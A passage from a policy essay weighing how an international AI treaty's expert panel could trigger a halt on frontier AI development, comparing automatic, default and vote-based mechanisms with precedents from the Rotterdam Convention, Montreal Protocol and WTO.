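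Automatic effect is the fastest option. Treaties already use it after governments have made a decision. When the parties to the Rotterdam Convention listed the pesticide terbufos in 2023, the listing took effect for all of them on 22 October (UK Government, 2024). Under an automatic halt clause, the panel would in effect make that decision for governments. A sentence such as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" could not serve as a trigger, so the panel would need to report a vote or a measured threshold. It would also need enough confidence to risk a false alarm that nobody could correct.

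A government that opposed a halt would try to prevent the finding that would trigger it. It could nominate sceptical experts, let its companies withhold test results or dispute whether a test met the treaty's definition. If that failed, it could withdraw from the treaty. Few governments with leading AI companies seem likely to sign a treaty with such a trigger.

Under the second link, governments could still stop a mistaken halt, but objectors could no longer prevent a halt by blocking a decision, because it would go ahead by default. The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut worked this way. The same rule would have reversed the result on chrysotile, since the six parties that objected in 2025 were less than 4% of the membership. The panel would not need to be as certain as under an automatic clause, because governments could review its finding.

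The World Trade Organization shows how a government can get around such a rule. Its members adopt a ruling on a trade dispute unless all of them agree to reject it, which almost never happens. But a losing country can appeal first, and the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. Since then a losing country has been able to keep a ruling from being adopted by appealing it. An AI treaty would be open to the same tactic if governments could leave seats on the panel empty, so panel members should stay in office until their successors take over.

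Drafters would also have to decide whose objections count. If a simple majority of states could cancel a halt, the countries that host frontier developers might lose the vote and leave the agreement. If those countries could cancel it themselves, two governments would hold a veto.

A duty on governments to meet and decide requires the least agreement from the panel. A minority of its members could reasonably have the power to call a meeting, much as a third of the European Union's AI panel can request information from a developer, because a false alarm would only take up a week of some diplomats' time. Given the United States' vote on the UN panel, this duty is probably the strongest link between a panel's findings and government action that it would accept at present, though it might not accept even that.

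The parties have discussed chrysotile at their meetings for almost twenty years, which shows how weak this link is. A treaty could make postponement harder by setting a deadline and requiring each government to vote publicly. It could also forbid new frontier training runs until the vote, which would remove the reward for delay. Such a freeze would restore a small automatic effect, so the panel would need stronger evidence than it needs to call a meeting. It would still need much less evidence than for an open-ended halt, particularly if the freeze lasted no longer than the 18 days that Anthropic's models were offline.
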